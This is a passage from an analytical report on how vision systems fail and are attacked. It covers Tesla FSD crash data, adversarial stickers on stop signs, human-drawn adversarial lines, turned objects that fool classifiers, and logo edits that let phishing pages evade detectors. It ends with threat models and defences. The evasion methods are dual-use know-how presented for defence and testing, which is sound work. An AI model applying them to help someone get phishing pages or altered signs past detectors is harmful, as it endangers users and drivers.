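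The public entries that remain can be hard to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three further deaths in crashes for which the filings list one of the two systems as engaged. "Engaged" is a loose term. In the July letter, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 450 metres in that time, and the driver may have been steering for most of it.

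Whether a missed object leads to a collision also depends on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, and in these cars on a human driver. A detector can lose a lorry for two seconds without consequence if the planner has stored its position. A crash can also happen when the detector works perfectly but the planner doesn't respond. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, let alone determined whether the cameras missed the patrol car, the planner mishandled it or the driver-monitoring system failed to detect that the driver was asleep.

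Tesla has begun to remove the human driver. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the company put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that Tesla's guide for emergency crews lists moderate rain, fog and snow among the conditions the car operates in. Because nobody on board can take over, a warning is no use, and a car that detects impaired cameras has to slow down or stop by itself.

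## Human effort compared with automated attacks

Testers can look for a vision system's failures without waiting for crashes, either by paying people to find them or by running a program that searches for them. Criminals who need to get past a vision system have the same two options, and some of the few records of what they do come from phishing.

### What an attack costs

Most research measures the resources an attack needs by the number of images the attacker shows to the model. An attack also takes time, skill, equipment such as a printer or a graphics card, and some access to the model. Defenders also need resources, mainly for new training data and retraining. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human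 effort.

A simple calculation combines these costs. Let S be the cost of setting up, t the cost of one try, and p the share of tries that make the model err. A person then checks each error at a cost c, and a share v of the errors turn out to be valid examples. After n tries, the average cost of a valid failure is

S/(npv) + t/(pv) + c/v

Suppose a person turns a toy in front of a camera, spends a minute on each try, and fools the model one time in four. This needs no setup, and the person can see that the toy is still recognisable, so each valid error takes four minutes to find on average. A program might take ten hours to set up and then try new images in almost no time. If someone spends a minute checking each error it finds and rejects half of them, each valid error takes another two minutes. The program takes less time overall only after 300 valid errors.

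An attacker may need only one failure, but a developer who wants images for retraining may need thousands. Two methods can therefore rank differently for attack and defence.

### Photographing 460 objects with a drone

Ho, Leung and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Child’s Play* (2019), studied attacks that a child could carry out by shaking a camera or turning an object. They flew a drone around 20 objects from each of 23 ImageNet classes, including telephones, hats and model trains. The drone stopped at eight evenly spaced points around each object and took 30 photographs at each stop, which differ slightly because it drifted while hovering. The full set has 110,400 photographs.

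The researchers then checked whether people still saw the same object. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at a front view for three quarters of a second, counted coloured dots as a distraction, then looked at a second photograph for the same length of time. In one version of the test they said whether it was the same image, and in another whether it showed the same object.

| Second photograph | "Same image" | "Same object" |
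|---|---|---|
| Identical to the first | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Same view, slight camera movement | 72.4% | 91.6% |
| Same object from another side | 7.5% | 81.5% |
| Different object | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The main attack used only pairs that the workers judged to show the same object. This makes the test stricter than most, but the workers only had to match two pictures, not name the object. People can match two photographs of an object without knowing what it is, and the front view gave the workers a clue that the classifiers did not get. The paper's assumption that people would recognise every remaining photograph is therefore too generous.

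Three classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs of these classes (AlexNet, ResNet34 and VGG16) recognised on average 73.7% of the slightly shaken front views and 47.2% of randomly chosen views from other sides. Turning the object thus added about 26 percentage points to the error rate, which was already about 26% for the front views.

### Failures cluster by object

Ho and colleagues also gave the attacker five photographs to choose from and counted only the one most likely to fool the network. Recognition of turned objects fell from 47.2% to 33.0%. If the network's errors on the five photographs had been independent, recognition would have fallen to 0.472⁵, or about 2%. The table gives the same comparison for the other test conditions.

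| Training photographs | Change | One at random | Worst of five | Worst of five if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Camera movement | 73.7% | 51.3% | 21.7% |
| ImageNet | Another side | 47.2% | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Front views from the drone | Camera movement | 82.0% | 66.2% | 37.1% |
| Front views from the drone | Another side | 63.7% | 49.3% | 10.5% |

Some of the five photographs may show the same side of the object, since there are only seven sides besides the front. This overlap can't explain the difference, because even three independent views would leave only 10.5% of the objects recognised in the ImageNet condition.

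The failures must cluster by object. For instance, the ImageNet figures would fit a collection in which the networks recognise 33% of the objects from every side and the other 67% from only about one side in five. The results by class support this. Bottles, lamps and bowls, which look similar from all sides, seldom fooled the networks, while telephones, radios and model trains often did. An attacker who can choose the object therefore gains more by switching to a telephone than by continuing to turn a bottle.

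### Are poses still expensive to defend against?

Ho and colleagues tried eight published defences. Five changed the training images, for example by blurring them, rotating them by up to 15°, or choosing the worst of ten such transformations. The other three trained the networks against small pixel changes. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, accuracy on turned objects stayed between 45.1% and 49.2%, so none made a real difference.

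Collecting more photographs worked much better. Training on drone photographs of 368 other objects, taken from all eight sides, raised recognition of turned objects from 47.2% to 79.1%, removing about 60% of the errors. The paper's summary reports that recognition reaches only 63.3% even with such data, but that figure is an average over three training sets, one of which contains no drone photographs.

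Training on front views alone, which show no other side of the object, raised recognition to 63.7%. About half of the improvement attributed to new angles may therefore come from other similarities between the training and test photographs, such as the same drone camera and similar surroundings. The gain would probably be smaller in a new place.

The paper argues that pose attacks are easy to carry out but hard to defend against, because a defender needs many examples and computers could not produce realistic new views of most objects. That limitation no longer holds, since GMVFool can search a reconstructed object in minutes for views that fool a model, and AdvDreamer needs only one photograph.

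Defending against these attacks has not become as easy as producing the images. Training with VIAT or Omniview-Tuning improved accuracy much less on real photographs than on rendered views. Large general models such as Gemini 1.5 Flash are better at recognising objects in unusual poses, but a small camera may not have the computing power to run one.

Real photographs are less expensive than the paper implies. Each usable ObjectNet photograph cost about 48 cents in wages, including the wages for rejected pictures. At that rate, photographing 368 objects once from each of eight sides would cost about $1,400. This estimate excludes the near-duplicates that the drone took and the work of finding the objects. An attacker with a phone still pays far less, but most companies that deploy vision systems could afford the defence.

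To test the claim fairly, researchers could train one network on the drone photographs and another on synthesised views of the same 368 objects. Comparing the two networks on the 92 objects that Ho and colleagues kept for the attack would show how much of the photographers' work a computer can now replace.

### Stickers and 3D-printed objects

Turning an object usually causes whatever error the model happens to make. An attacker who wants a particular error needs more preparation. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed black and white stickers that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45. Their method has both automated and manual steps:

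1. Photograph the sign from different distances and angles, and make further copies by cropping the pictures and changing their brightness.
2. Use the classifier's gradient to find the parts of the sign where changes have the most effect.
3. Restrict the changes to a few patches there, shaped like graffiti, so that passers-by will ignore them.
4. Optimise the colours of the patches, then print them and stick them on.

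In the fourth step, the program minimises

λ‖Mδ‖ₚ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(Mδ)), y*)]

The mask M keeps the change δ inside the patches, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on large changes. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the average loss over photographs xᵢ for the attacker's target label y*, where Tᵢ moves and tilts the patches to match the sign in each photograph. Averaging over the photographs makes the stickers work from many positions.

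The stickers produced the chosen label in every photograph of the laboratory test and in 84.8% of video frames from an approaching car. Against a second classifier, a sticker attack succeeded in 80% of the stationary conditions and 87.5% of the frames. The materials are cheap, but the attacker needs white-box access. Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers they had trained themselves. They suggest that an attacker could copy a car's model by reverse engineering it, which would take far more skilled work than cutting out the stickers.

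Eykholt and colleagues describe parallel work by Athalye and colleagues, who 3D-printed small replicas of objects with altered surfaces. Ho and colleagues point out that such an attack requires knowledge of fabrication and is easier to defend against. The surface pattern exists as a computer file, so a defender can render the object from any angle and train on the images.

### A program places the lines and a person draws them

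In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples*, Khachaturov, Gao and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that a person can carry out with just a marker pen. A program computes where to draw a few straight black lines on a picture, and the person copies them by eye. The program starts with random lines, uses the gradient to keep those with the most influence on the model's answer, and shifts their ends to increase the loss. It adds new random lines every 100 steps and runs for up to 10,000 steps.

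People can't copy a line exactly, so a "robust" version of the program allows for mistakes. It averages the loss over four copies of the drawing, moving the ends of each line by up to 2.5% of the image size and erasing a quarter of the drawn pixels.

On screen, one line changed a small YOLOv8 classifier's label on 15.2% of 500 photographs, four lines on 54.8%, nine on 81.8% and twelve on 87.8%. On paper, four people each copied lines onto 80 printed pictures. The researchers scanned the results and left out every picture whose label had already changed in the unmarked print, about a third of them.

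Among the remaining drawings meant to cause any error, robust drawings changed the label 77.8% of the time and ordinary ones 46.2%. These percentages fit 21 out of 27 and 18 out of 39, so the samples are small. Robust drawings with three to seven lines always worked, while those with eight to twelve worked 68.4% of the time. The trend on screen was the opposite, probably because people copy a few lines more accurately than many.

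Four students also used black tape to copy a pattern around a paper cup. The model had classified the cup as a beer glass, but every copy changed the classification, typically to "bucket" or "paintbrush", even when the tape was visibly out of place.

The people in these tests needed no training because the program chose where to place the lines. It had white-box access and ran on a server with four graphics cards, and it was so slow that the researchers limited the main test to 500 photographs. The participants wrote down how long each drawing took, but the paper doesn't report the times. The researchers could test what people can do without the program by letting them place the lines themselves and comparing the results with random lines.

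### What criminals do to phishing detectors

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank, shop or email service to steal passwords. Some detectors compare a screenshot of the page, or the logo on it, with stored images of well-known brands. If the page looks like a brand's but has a different address, the detector blocks it. Phishers therefore need pages that the image model fails to match to the brand but that people still mistake for the real one.

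*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind that blocks pages closely resembling a known brand, lets through pages that resemble none, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained a commercial detector's roughly 9,000 uncertain cases from July 2022. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data.

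The researchers then examined a small subset of the other pages and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) mentions blurry logos and patterned backgrounds among the tactics on 100 such pages. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of this detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. They found no sign that any attacker had used gradients, and no such case in a public database of AI incidents.

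They also say that they cannot prove the absence of gradient attacks, which their sample could easily miss. A fully successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never reach the analysts' queue or appear among the 9,000 cases. The sample shows that simple tricks are common and still work, but it provides little evidence of how rare optimised attacks are. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same lack of evidence for attacks on systems that detect network intrusions.

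A 2021 contest offers a rare comparison between the number of tries an attack needs and the time it takes. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few tries as possible. The winning team needed 320 tries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their own expertise. Attacks are usually judged by the number of tries, which favors the winning team, but an attacker short of time might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

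In practice, attackers may not be able to rely on hundreds of tries. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that send large numbers of queries. Its response is also delayed, so an attacker may not learn which attempt failed or why. Black-box searches that work well in a laboratory need a clear answer to every try, which such a system doesn't give.

### Do the evasive pages still fool people?

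A phishing page that gets past a detector still fails if visitors recognise it as fake. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had evaded a commercial detector to 126 participants, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including computer experts, but most participants easily spotted the clumsy ones.

Yuan and colleagues compared evasive phishing pages with ordinary ones by showing 470 people 15 screenshots each. Participants knew that some of the pages were fake. They recognised 51% of ordinary phishing pages and 63% of real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Of the evasive pages the researchers made themselves, participants spotted 85% of those with added spelling mistakes, but only 50% to 56% of those with a new background, extra images at the bottom or a visible password.

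The real evasive pages fooled people 37% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary ones. Evasive pages would still fool more people overall if the detector blocked more than about a quarter of ordinary pages, since 0.75 × 49% is about 37%. This estimate is rough, because the two groups of pages imitated different mixes of brands and the participants were more alert than people usually are online, but it shows why an attacker might accept a cruder page to get past the detector.

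### Simple edits and optimised pixel changes

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors from the research literature on pages from 451,514 real phishing sites. To find out why detectors failed, they inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors, and they sorted the causes by hand for the four that relied on logos.

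About 60% of those 4,000 pages had a visibly different logo, or none. The most common difference, on 11% of the pages, was an outdated logo. Other pages combined the logo with another one (7%), added text to the image (7%), removed the logo (5%) or changed its colour (5%). Some of these changes were probably deliberate, but a phisher who copies a brand's old login page can evade a detector without meaning to.

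On the other 40%, the logo closely resembled the stored one, but the detector still missed the page. Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be adjusting logos to stay just below the detector's threshold. The evidence for this is thin, because they selected pages that the detectors had missed, so the similarity scores had to be below the threshold. Compressing or resizing an image could also lower its score.

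They also edited the logos of 110 brands themselves, which allows a more direct comparison of simple and optimised changes. The table shows how often two of the detectors caught pages with a misspelt web address.

| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| New colours | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| New font | 34.7% | 13.2% |
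| Upper or lower case changed | 35.6% | 11.1% |
| Moved | 59.5% | 19.3% |
| Small optimised pixel changes | 58.8% | 21.0% |

Changing the logo's colours, which takes minutes in an image editor, did far more damage than the optimised pixel changes. But the pixel changes were small enough to be hard to see, while anyone can notice a missing logo. Ji and colleagues also cite attacks that change fonts or generate entire logos, and those might do better. The simple edits are the better choice for an attacker who doesn't need to hide the change from a careful observer.

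The defence can also take little effort. Ji and colleagues added 103 newer variants to a list of 3,064 stored logos and retrained the detectors. On brands the detectors already covered, Phishpedia's detection rate rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. Someone has to keep collecting new logos, but this takes much less effort than photographing hundreds of objects from every side.

### Exploring a scene by hand

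People can also search for failures with software, which combines human judgement with a computer's speed. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) introduces Perturber, a web page that shows a three-dimensional dog or vehicle next to a classifier's predictions. Sliders control more than 20 properties, including the camera, lighting, texture and background, and the predictions update as the user moves them.

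Five machine-learning researchers tried the tool, most of them for about an hour. Two had helped design it, so their praise for it is weaker evidence than their findings. Three of the five noticed that an adversarially trained model was surprisingly sensitive to changes such as rotation and zoom, and two noticed that it depended heavily on the background.

Sietzen and colleagues then tested these impressions on another network. On photographs with misleading backgrounds, an adversarially trained ResNet50 was right 12.3% of the time and a standard one 22.3%; random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The adversarially trained network's answers also varied more when the camera moved around three of the four objects they tried. Moayeri and colleagues' later results on a larger set of models agree with the finding about backgrounds.

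Experts told the researchers that a scripted experiment of this sort takes several hours to set up. An hour with Perturber can therefore save time in choosing what to test, but the scripted experiment is still needed to check whether an impression is true. The researchers did not count failures, so the study does not show how much effort it takes to find each one.

### Steering a search through web images

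Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, did measure what people found in a fixed time. Their tool, AdaVision, helps a user find a kind of image that a model often gets wrong:

1. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion web images.
2. The model under test processes the images, and the user marks some of its answers as right or wrong, or an image as off-topic.
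3. The tool combines the embeddings of up to three images, preferably failures, with the embedding of the topic, and retrieves images close to the result.
4. A small classifier learns from the user's marks and puts likely failures at the top of the list. The user then repeats the process.

GPT-3 also suggests new topics based on those that have produced many failures. The search is directed, and a person decides what counts as an error.

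Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field used AdaVision and a plain version that searched only by topic to look for failures, spending 15 to 20 minutes with each. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve people found at least two distinct weaknesses with it, compared with one person using the plain version. In one case, a commercial detector from Google missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

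Gao and colleagues also compared the topics users found with AdaVision to those from Domino, a program that groups a model's errors on a test set and writes a description of each group. They collected new images for each topic and measured how often the classifier ViT-H/14 failed on them. The average failure rate was 28.5% for AdaVision topics, 7% to 9% for two versions of Domino, and 1.3% for plain topics such as "a photo of a banana". At these rates, a tester would have to check about 75 images from plain topics to find one failure, but only three or four from an AdaVision topic.

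Human effort only partly explains AdaVision's advantage over Domino. Domino worked from ImageNet's test photographs, where ViT-H/14 makes few errors, while AdaVision's users could search billions of web images. Domino's average also excludes topics whose descriptions made no sense or did not mention the object. These were 61.6% of the topics from one version of Domino and 33.3% from the other. A fairer comparison would use a program that could search the same web images and reject meaningless topics.

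Failures that people can describe in a few words appear to take little data or human effort to fix. To repair them, Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 images from 30 topics, collected in about two hours of AdaVision sessions. Accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. Retraining on 600 ordinary images of the same objects raised accuracy on those topics to 82.5%, so roughly half of the gain came from having more images and the rest from choosing the right ones.

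Researchers use a similar loop to find questions that vision-language models answer wrongly. A person looks at a photograph, writes a question, reads the model's answer and keeps rewriting the question until the answer is wrong. The photograph doesn't have to change, so this tests the model's understanding more than its response to natural variation. To compare the effort involved with AdaVision's, a study would have to record the time per question, the number of attempts, and how many questions other people reject as ambiguous.

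### Programs that make their own test images

Image generators let a program produce test images that nobody has photographed. Gao and colleagues describe an early system by Wiles and colleagues that groups a classifier's errors, writes a caption for each group, and has a generator create more images to match. Gao and colleagues report that the topics from their own system's users had failure rates orders of magnitude higher than those from the Wiles system. But the Wiles system generated its images, while theirs took images from the web, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human guidance.

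Newer systems adjust their tests to the model's answers without a person choosing each step. For example, Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to produce the misleading animal images in their audit, and Sorokin and Friedl used one to produce car-cabin scenes. Neither study compares its algorithm with people, who might have thought of other descriptions or cabin scenes.

The automation mostly moves human work from finding failures to checking them. Volunteers had to check the realism scores behind AdvDreamer. Sorokin and Friedl needed up to seven minutes on average to rebuild each scene in a real car, much longer than a computer takes to render one. In the cost formula, these systems reduce t but can increase c, and they reduce v if the generator draws the wrong object.

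None of these studies gives people and a program the same model, deployment domain and budget. A useful comparison could give each side eight hours with a detector and a list of permitted conditions, and let the people use a tool like AdaVision. Independent judges would count the distinct failures that are still valid and recur with a real camera. The program's eight hours would have to include the time spent writing it, or the comparison would favour automation.

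## Threat models for deployed vision systems

People and programs can find far more failures than a developer can fix, so someone has to decide which ones matter and record that decision in a threat model. For an attack, the threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and for accidents, which conditions the system will meet and how often. Fog and a phisher's recoloured logo can both make an image model err, but only the phisher will respond to a fix by trying something else.

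### The rules of the game

Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack as a game and want researchers to state its rules before they propose a defence. These rules include the attacker's goal and knowledge. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box access down to a limited number of black-box queries.

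It also matters whether the attacker or the defender has to commit to a method first. If the attacker commits first, for example to always adding the same kind of noise, the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the defender commits first, the model must withstand every method the attacker might think of later. Most research on pixel changes assumes this second order, which is harder for the defender. In spam filtering, the two sides take turns. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter that resisted deliberately misspelt words, even though no spam filter is perfect, because spammers were using that trick at the time.

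The remaining rule sets how freely the attacker can choose the input. The paper distinguishes five degrees of freedom.

| Degree of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
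| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Walking past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

The right threat model often depends on who else sees the input. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a recording of someone's television screen. An attacker facing an unattended face-recognition camera could hold up anything, but if a guard is watching, the disguise has to pass for a real, mostly uncovered face.

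The rules must also specify who picks the starting image. A harasser who wants to post a particular picture of a particular person has to start from that picture, while someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a site can choose one the filter misses.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found none. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had used rules closer to this threat model than to any other. Unusual viewpoints and bad light belong to threat models that give the attacker more freedom, because an unedited photograph of a real object looks genuine even from a strange angle.

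### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on small adversarial changes often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to stop. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is much easier. Doing so takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or cover it with a picture of another sign. A subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the model in the car.

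Signs also blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Improving the detector would not help with a fallen sign, because no stop sign is standing there and the detector has technically made no error. A self-driving car therefore has to handle missing signs safely, and a car that can do so is also safer when someone tampers with a sign.

The same reasoning applies to other popular examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little from a number plate that software misreads, because a person can review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in the photograph makes it unreadable to both the software and the reviewer. Someone who has to get past both a camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

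The argument is convincing for an attacker who wants one crash at one junction, but attackers also want to avoid being caught. Human drivers notice a fallen sign, and somebody reports it. A sticker that misleads only detectors could stay up for weeks, and an attacker could put copies on a hundred signs. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may last longer, but they regard this as an advantage, not a requirement. The shadows that Zhong and colleagues cast on road signs leave no mark, and after the search for an effective shadow, an attacker needs only an object that blocks the light.

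Research on small pixel changes is also useful outside security because it offers an easy way to test a model on new pictures without checking their labels. Ian Goodfellow adds that this basic research may later help with security. He and two colleagues had introduced the small-change problem as a toy problem, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder ones.

By 2018, defences against small pixel changes had not carried over to other kinds of change. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within the limit on pixel changes it was designed for. When they changed only background pixels that did not affect the digit, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six tries. Similarly, later work found that CLIP models hardened against pixel changes did worse than ordinary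 CLIP on ImageNet-A.

### Who chooses the conditions

Gilmer and colleagues' rules describe attackers. A threat model that also covers accidents can start with the question of who, if anyone, chose the conditions in which the vision system failed.

In an accidental failure, nobody chose the conditions; for example, the sun happened to be low when a car reached a sign. The risk depends on how common each condition is, so the right measure is the frequency-weighted error. A tester measures the error rate in each condition, multiplies it by that condition's share of use, and adds up the results.

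Selection means a person waits for natural conditions in which the model is weak, or picks from the objects and images already available, without changing anything. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures people had posted that fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some showed ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone and a granola bar. Worst-of-k fits this behaviour, with k set to the number of tries the person can make. If the person knows only that the model is weak in low sun, the chance of an error on each try is the model's error rate in low sun.

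In the rearrangement threat model, someone changes the scene by ordinary means, such as dressing a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, turning an object, moving a lamp or parking a van in front of a sign. Testers can still use worst-of-k, which takes the model's worst result over k sampled scenes, but they have to sample from a wider domain because people can create arrangements that rarely occur on their own.

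An attacker who can optimise uses the model's answers or its internals to decide what to change next. Testing against this attacker requires a directed search with the same access and number of queries. The tester should also run worst-of-k, because the attacker can try changes at random too. If the directed search finds fewer failures than the random draws, it has probably got stuck. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test. For example, ten random tries outperformed the gradient search over rotations by Engstrom and colleagues.

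### A sign detector in low sun

An accident and an act of selection can involve exactly the same image, but the odds differ. Take an invented sign detector that misses 1 sign in 100,000 in clear light and 1 in 1,000 in low sun, with low sun making up 2% of all encounters. Its average miss rate is

0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.0000298

or about 3 in 100,000. Someone who picks low sun faces a detector that misses 1 sign in 1,000, so the odds are about 34 times worse for the defender than the average suggests.

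A company can calculate this factor without knowing either miss rate. Low sun accounts for 0.00002 of the 0.0000298, which is 67% of the misses, but for only 2% of the encounters, and 67 divided by 2 is about 34. In general,

error rate in a condition / average error rate = share of failures / share of use

Incident reports can supply the share of failures if incidents are equally likely to be reported in all conditions. The share of use has to come from mileage and weather records, which the public documents of NHTSA's Tesla investigation don't include. The factor can't exceed one divided by the condition's share of use, or 50 in this example.

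Random testing would probably overlook the weakness. In 10,000 random encounters, the tester should expect 0.3 misses and has a 74% chance of seeing none. The same number of encounters in low sun would produce about ten. Testing each condition separately, then weighting the results by how often each condition occurs, therefore gives a better estimate of the average miss rate. It also gives the miss rate for an attacker who waits for sunset.

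If a car's vision system misses a sign in low sun once in 1,000 passes, an attacker who needs a particular car to miss it will usually fail, but one who would settle for any car has an even chance of a miss after about 700 cars have passed. This assumes that misses are independent. If a few badly placed signs cause most of the misses, an attacker who finds one of those signs needs far fewer cars. Rearranging or optimising the scene can raise the miss rate much further. In one video, the shadow found by search made a classifier misread the sign in all 220 frames.

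### How many attackers justify a defence?

Hardening a model against attack can make it less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose hardening raises the ordinary error rate by c, lowers the error rate under attack by g, and attackers supply a share a of all inputs. If every error costs the same, hardening reduces the total number of errors when

a > c / (c + g)

If hardening a model lowers its accuracy by 3 percentage points on ordinary images and raises it by 40 under attack, hardening improves overall accuracy only when attackers supply more than about 7% of the inputs. In a real comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, one hardened model was worth using if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. The comparison used a ten-step attack. A stronger attack would probably reduce the gain under attack and so raise the threshold.

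Errors rarely do equal harm. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, g is weighted by 100 and the threshold falls to less than 0.1%. Very few road signs are altered to fool a car, so their share could be below even that threshold. By contrast, people trying to evade a moderation filter may submit a large share of the images it should block.

### Driver assistance, a gate and a moderation filter

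The same four cases look very different in three common systems.

| Conditions arise by | Driver assistance | Face recognition at a gate | Image moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Low sun hides a sign | Backlight makes the gate refuse an employee | The filter blocks a holiday photograph |
| Selection | A fraudster stages a collision at sunset | A banned group sends whoever the system recognises worst | A user uploads picture after picture until one passes |
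| Rearrangement | A vandal puts a bag over a sign | A visitor wears a wig or a mask | A user crops the picture or films it on a screen |
| Optimisation | A program designs a sticker or shadow | A program designs patterned glasses | A program adjusts the pixels |

For driver assistance, most testing should cover errors that occur without an attacker. Cars meet low sun every day, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues found no case of a gradient attack in a public database of AI incidents. Developers should therefore start by measuring error weighted by how often each condition occurs, with enough tests in each rare condition to estimate its error rate. They should test rearranged scenes next, because storms and roadworks produce many of the same scenes as vandals. Optimised attacks are less likely but could affect many cars at once, since cars with the same software share weaknesses. A developer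 could run a directed search for these weaknesses in simulation on each new software version, then test the worst results with real signs.

At a gate, attackers have more influence over the conditions. In one scenario from Gilmer and colleagues, a group is banned and needs to get only one member inside. If the system misses 1% of banned faces and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 members gets in is 18% when each tries once. If they come when the lighting raises the miss rate to 5%, the chance is 64%. Neither risk would be visible in an error rate averaged over all visitors.

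A gate that admits anyone who matches an enrolled face can let in strangers who aren't trying to deceive it. If it compares each visitor with 10,000 enrolled people and wrongly declares a match once in a million comparisons, it will admit about 1% of strangers. The operator should measure wrong admissions and wrong refusals separately, because a refused employee can go to the reception desk, while nobody may notice an intruder.

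People who upload pictures control nearly everything about them and can try again within seconds. If a filter misses 2% of prohibited pictures, a user who uploads 100 different ones has an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Closing the account after three refusals cuts the chance to about 6%, though the user may be able to open another. Worst-of-k is the natural measure here, and the site can reduce k by changing its rules. The frequency-weighted error still matters for everyone else. If the filter wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 innocent pictures, a site with ten million innocent uploads a day blocks 10,000 of them.

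### Defences that tolerate errors

Limits on uploads protect a filter without making its model more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues recommend looking for other such measures in the system. They also note that a social media site may be able to use a weak classifier if its users can report what the classifier missed.

**Other sensors and sources.** A second source helps most when it fails for different reasons than the camera does. The iPhone's face unlock uses a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as an ordinary picture, which makes some attacks harder, although people have still fooled it. In the low-sun example, the car could carry a map of stop signs. If the map lacks 1 sign in 100, regardless of the light, the car overlooks only 1 sign in 100,000 in low sun, the same as the camera alone in clear light. The map also helps when a sign has fallen over, but the car will sometimes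 stop for a sign that workers have removed. The software must also act on the second source. The Tesla in the Williston crash had working radar, but its software did not act on it for crossing traffic.

**Several views over time.** A camera sees a sign in many frames as the car approaches. If the detector misses each frame with probability p, independently, it misses all n frames with probability pⁿ. But some causes last for the whole approach. If that happens with probability c, the chance of missing the sign is

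c + (1 − c)pⁿ

For p = 10% and n = 5, independent errors cause only 1 failure in 100,000 approaches. If glare covers the sign throughout 1 approach in 1,000, the total failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000, and extra frames cannot lower it below that. Extra frames help against a bad viewing angle if the car moves far enough to leave the range of bad angles, but they help much less against a low sun straight ahead.

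**Abstention.** A model can decline to answer and leave the decision to someone or something else. If q is the probability that its answer is right, C is the cost of a wrong answer and a is now the cost of abstaining, it should abstain when

(1 − q)C > a

If a wrong admission at a gate costs as much as 500 manual checks, the system should call a guard whenever the model's confidence is below 99.8%. This rule fails when the model is confidently wrong, as Inception-v3 was on many unusual poses. An attacker can also use optimisation to search for confident errors. A separate check of whether the image is readable can catch some of these errors.

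A system that abstains also needs a fallback. The gate can stay shut until a guard arrives, but a car at motorway speed has to keep making decisions, so it must slow down safely or give the driver enough warning to take over. Attackers may provoke abstention, for instance by shining a lamp into the camera to keep the gate closed. The operator has to decide whether that counts as a safe outcome or a successful attack.

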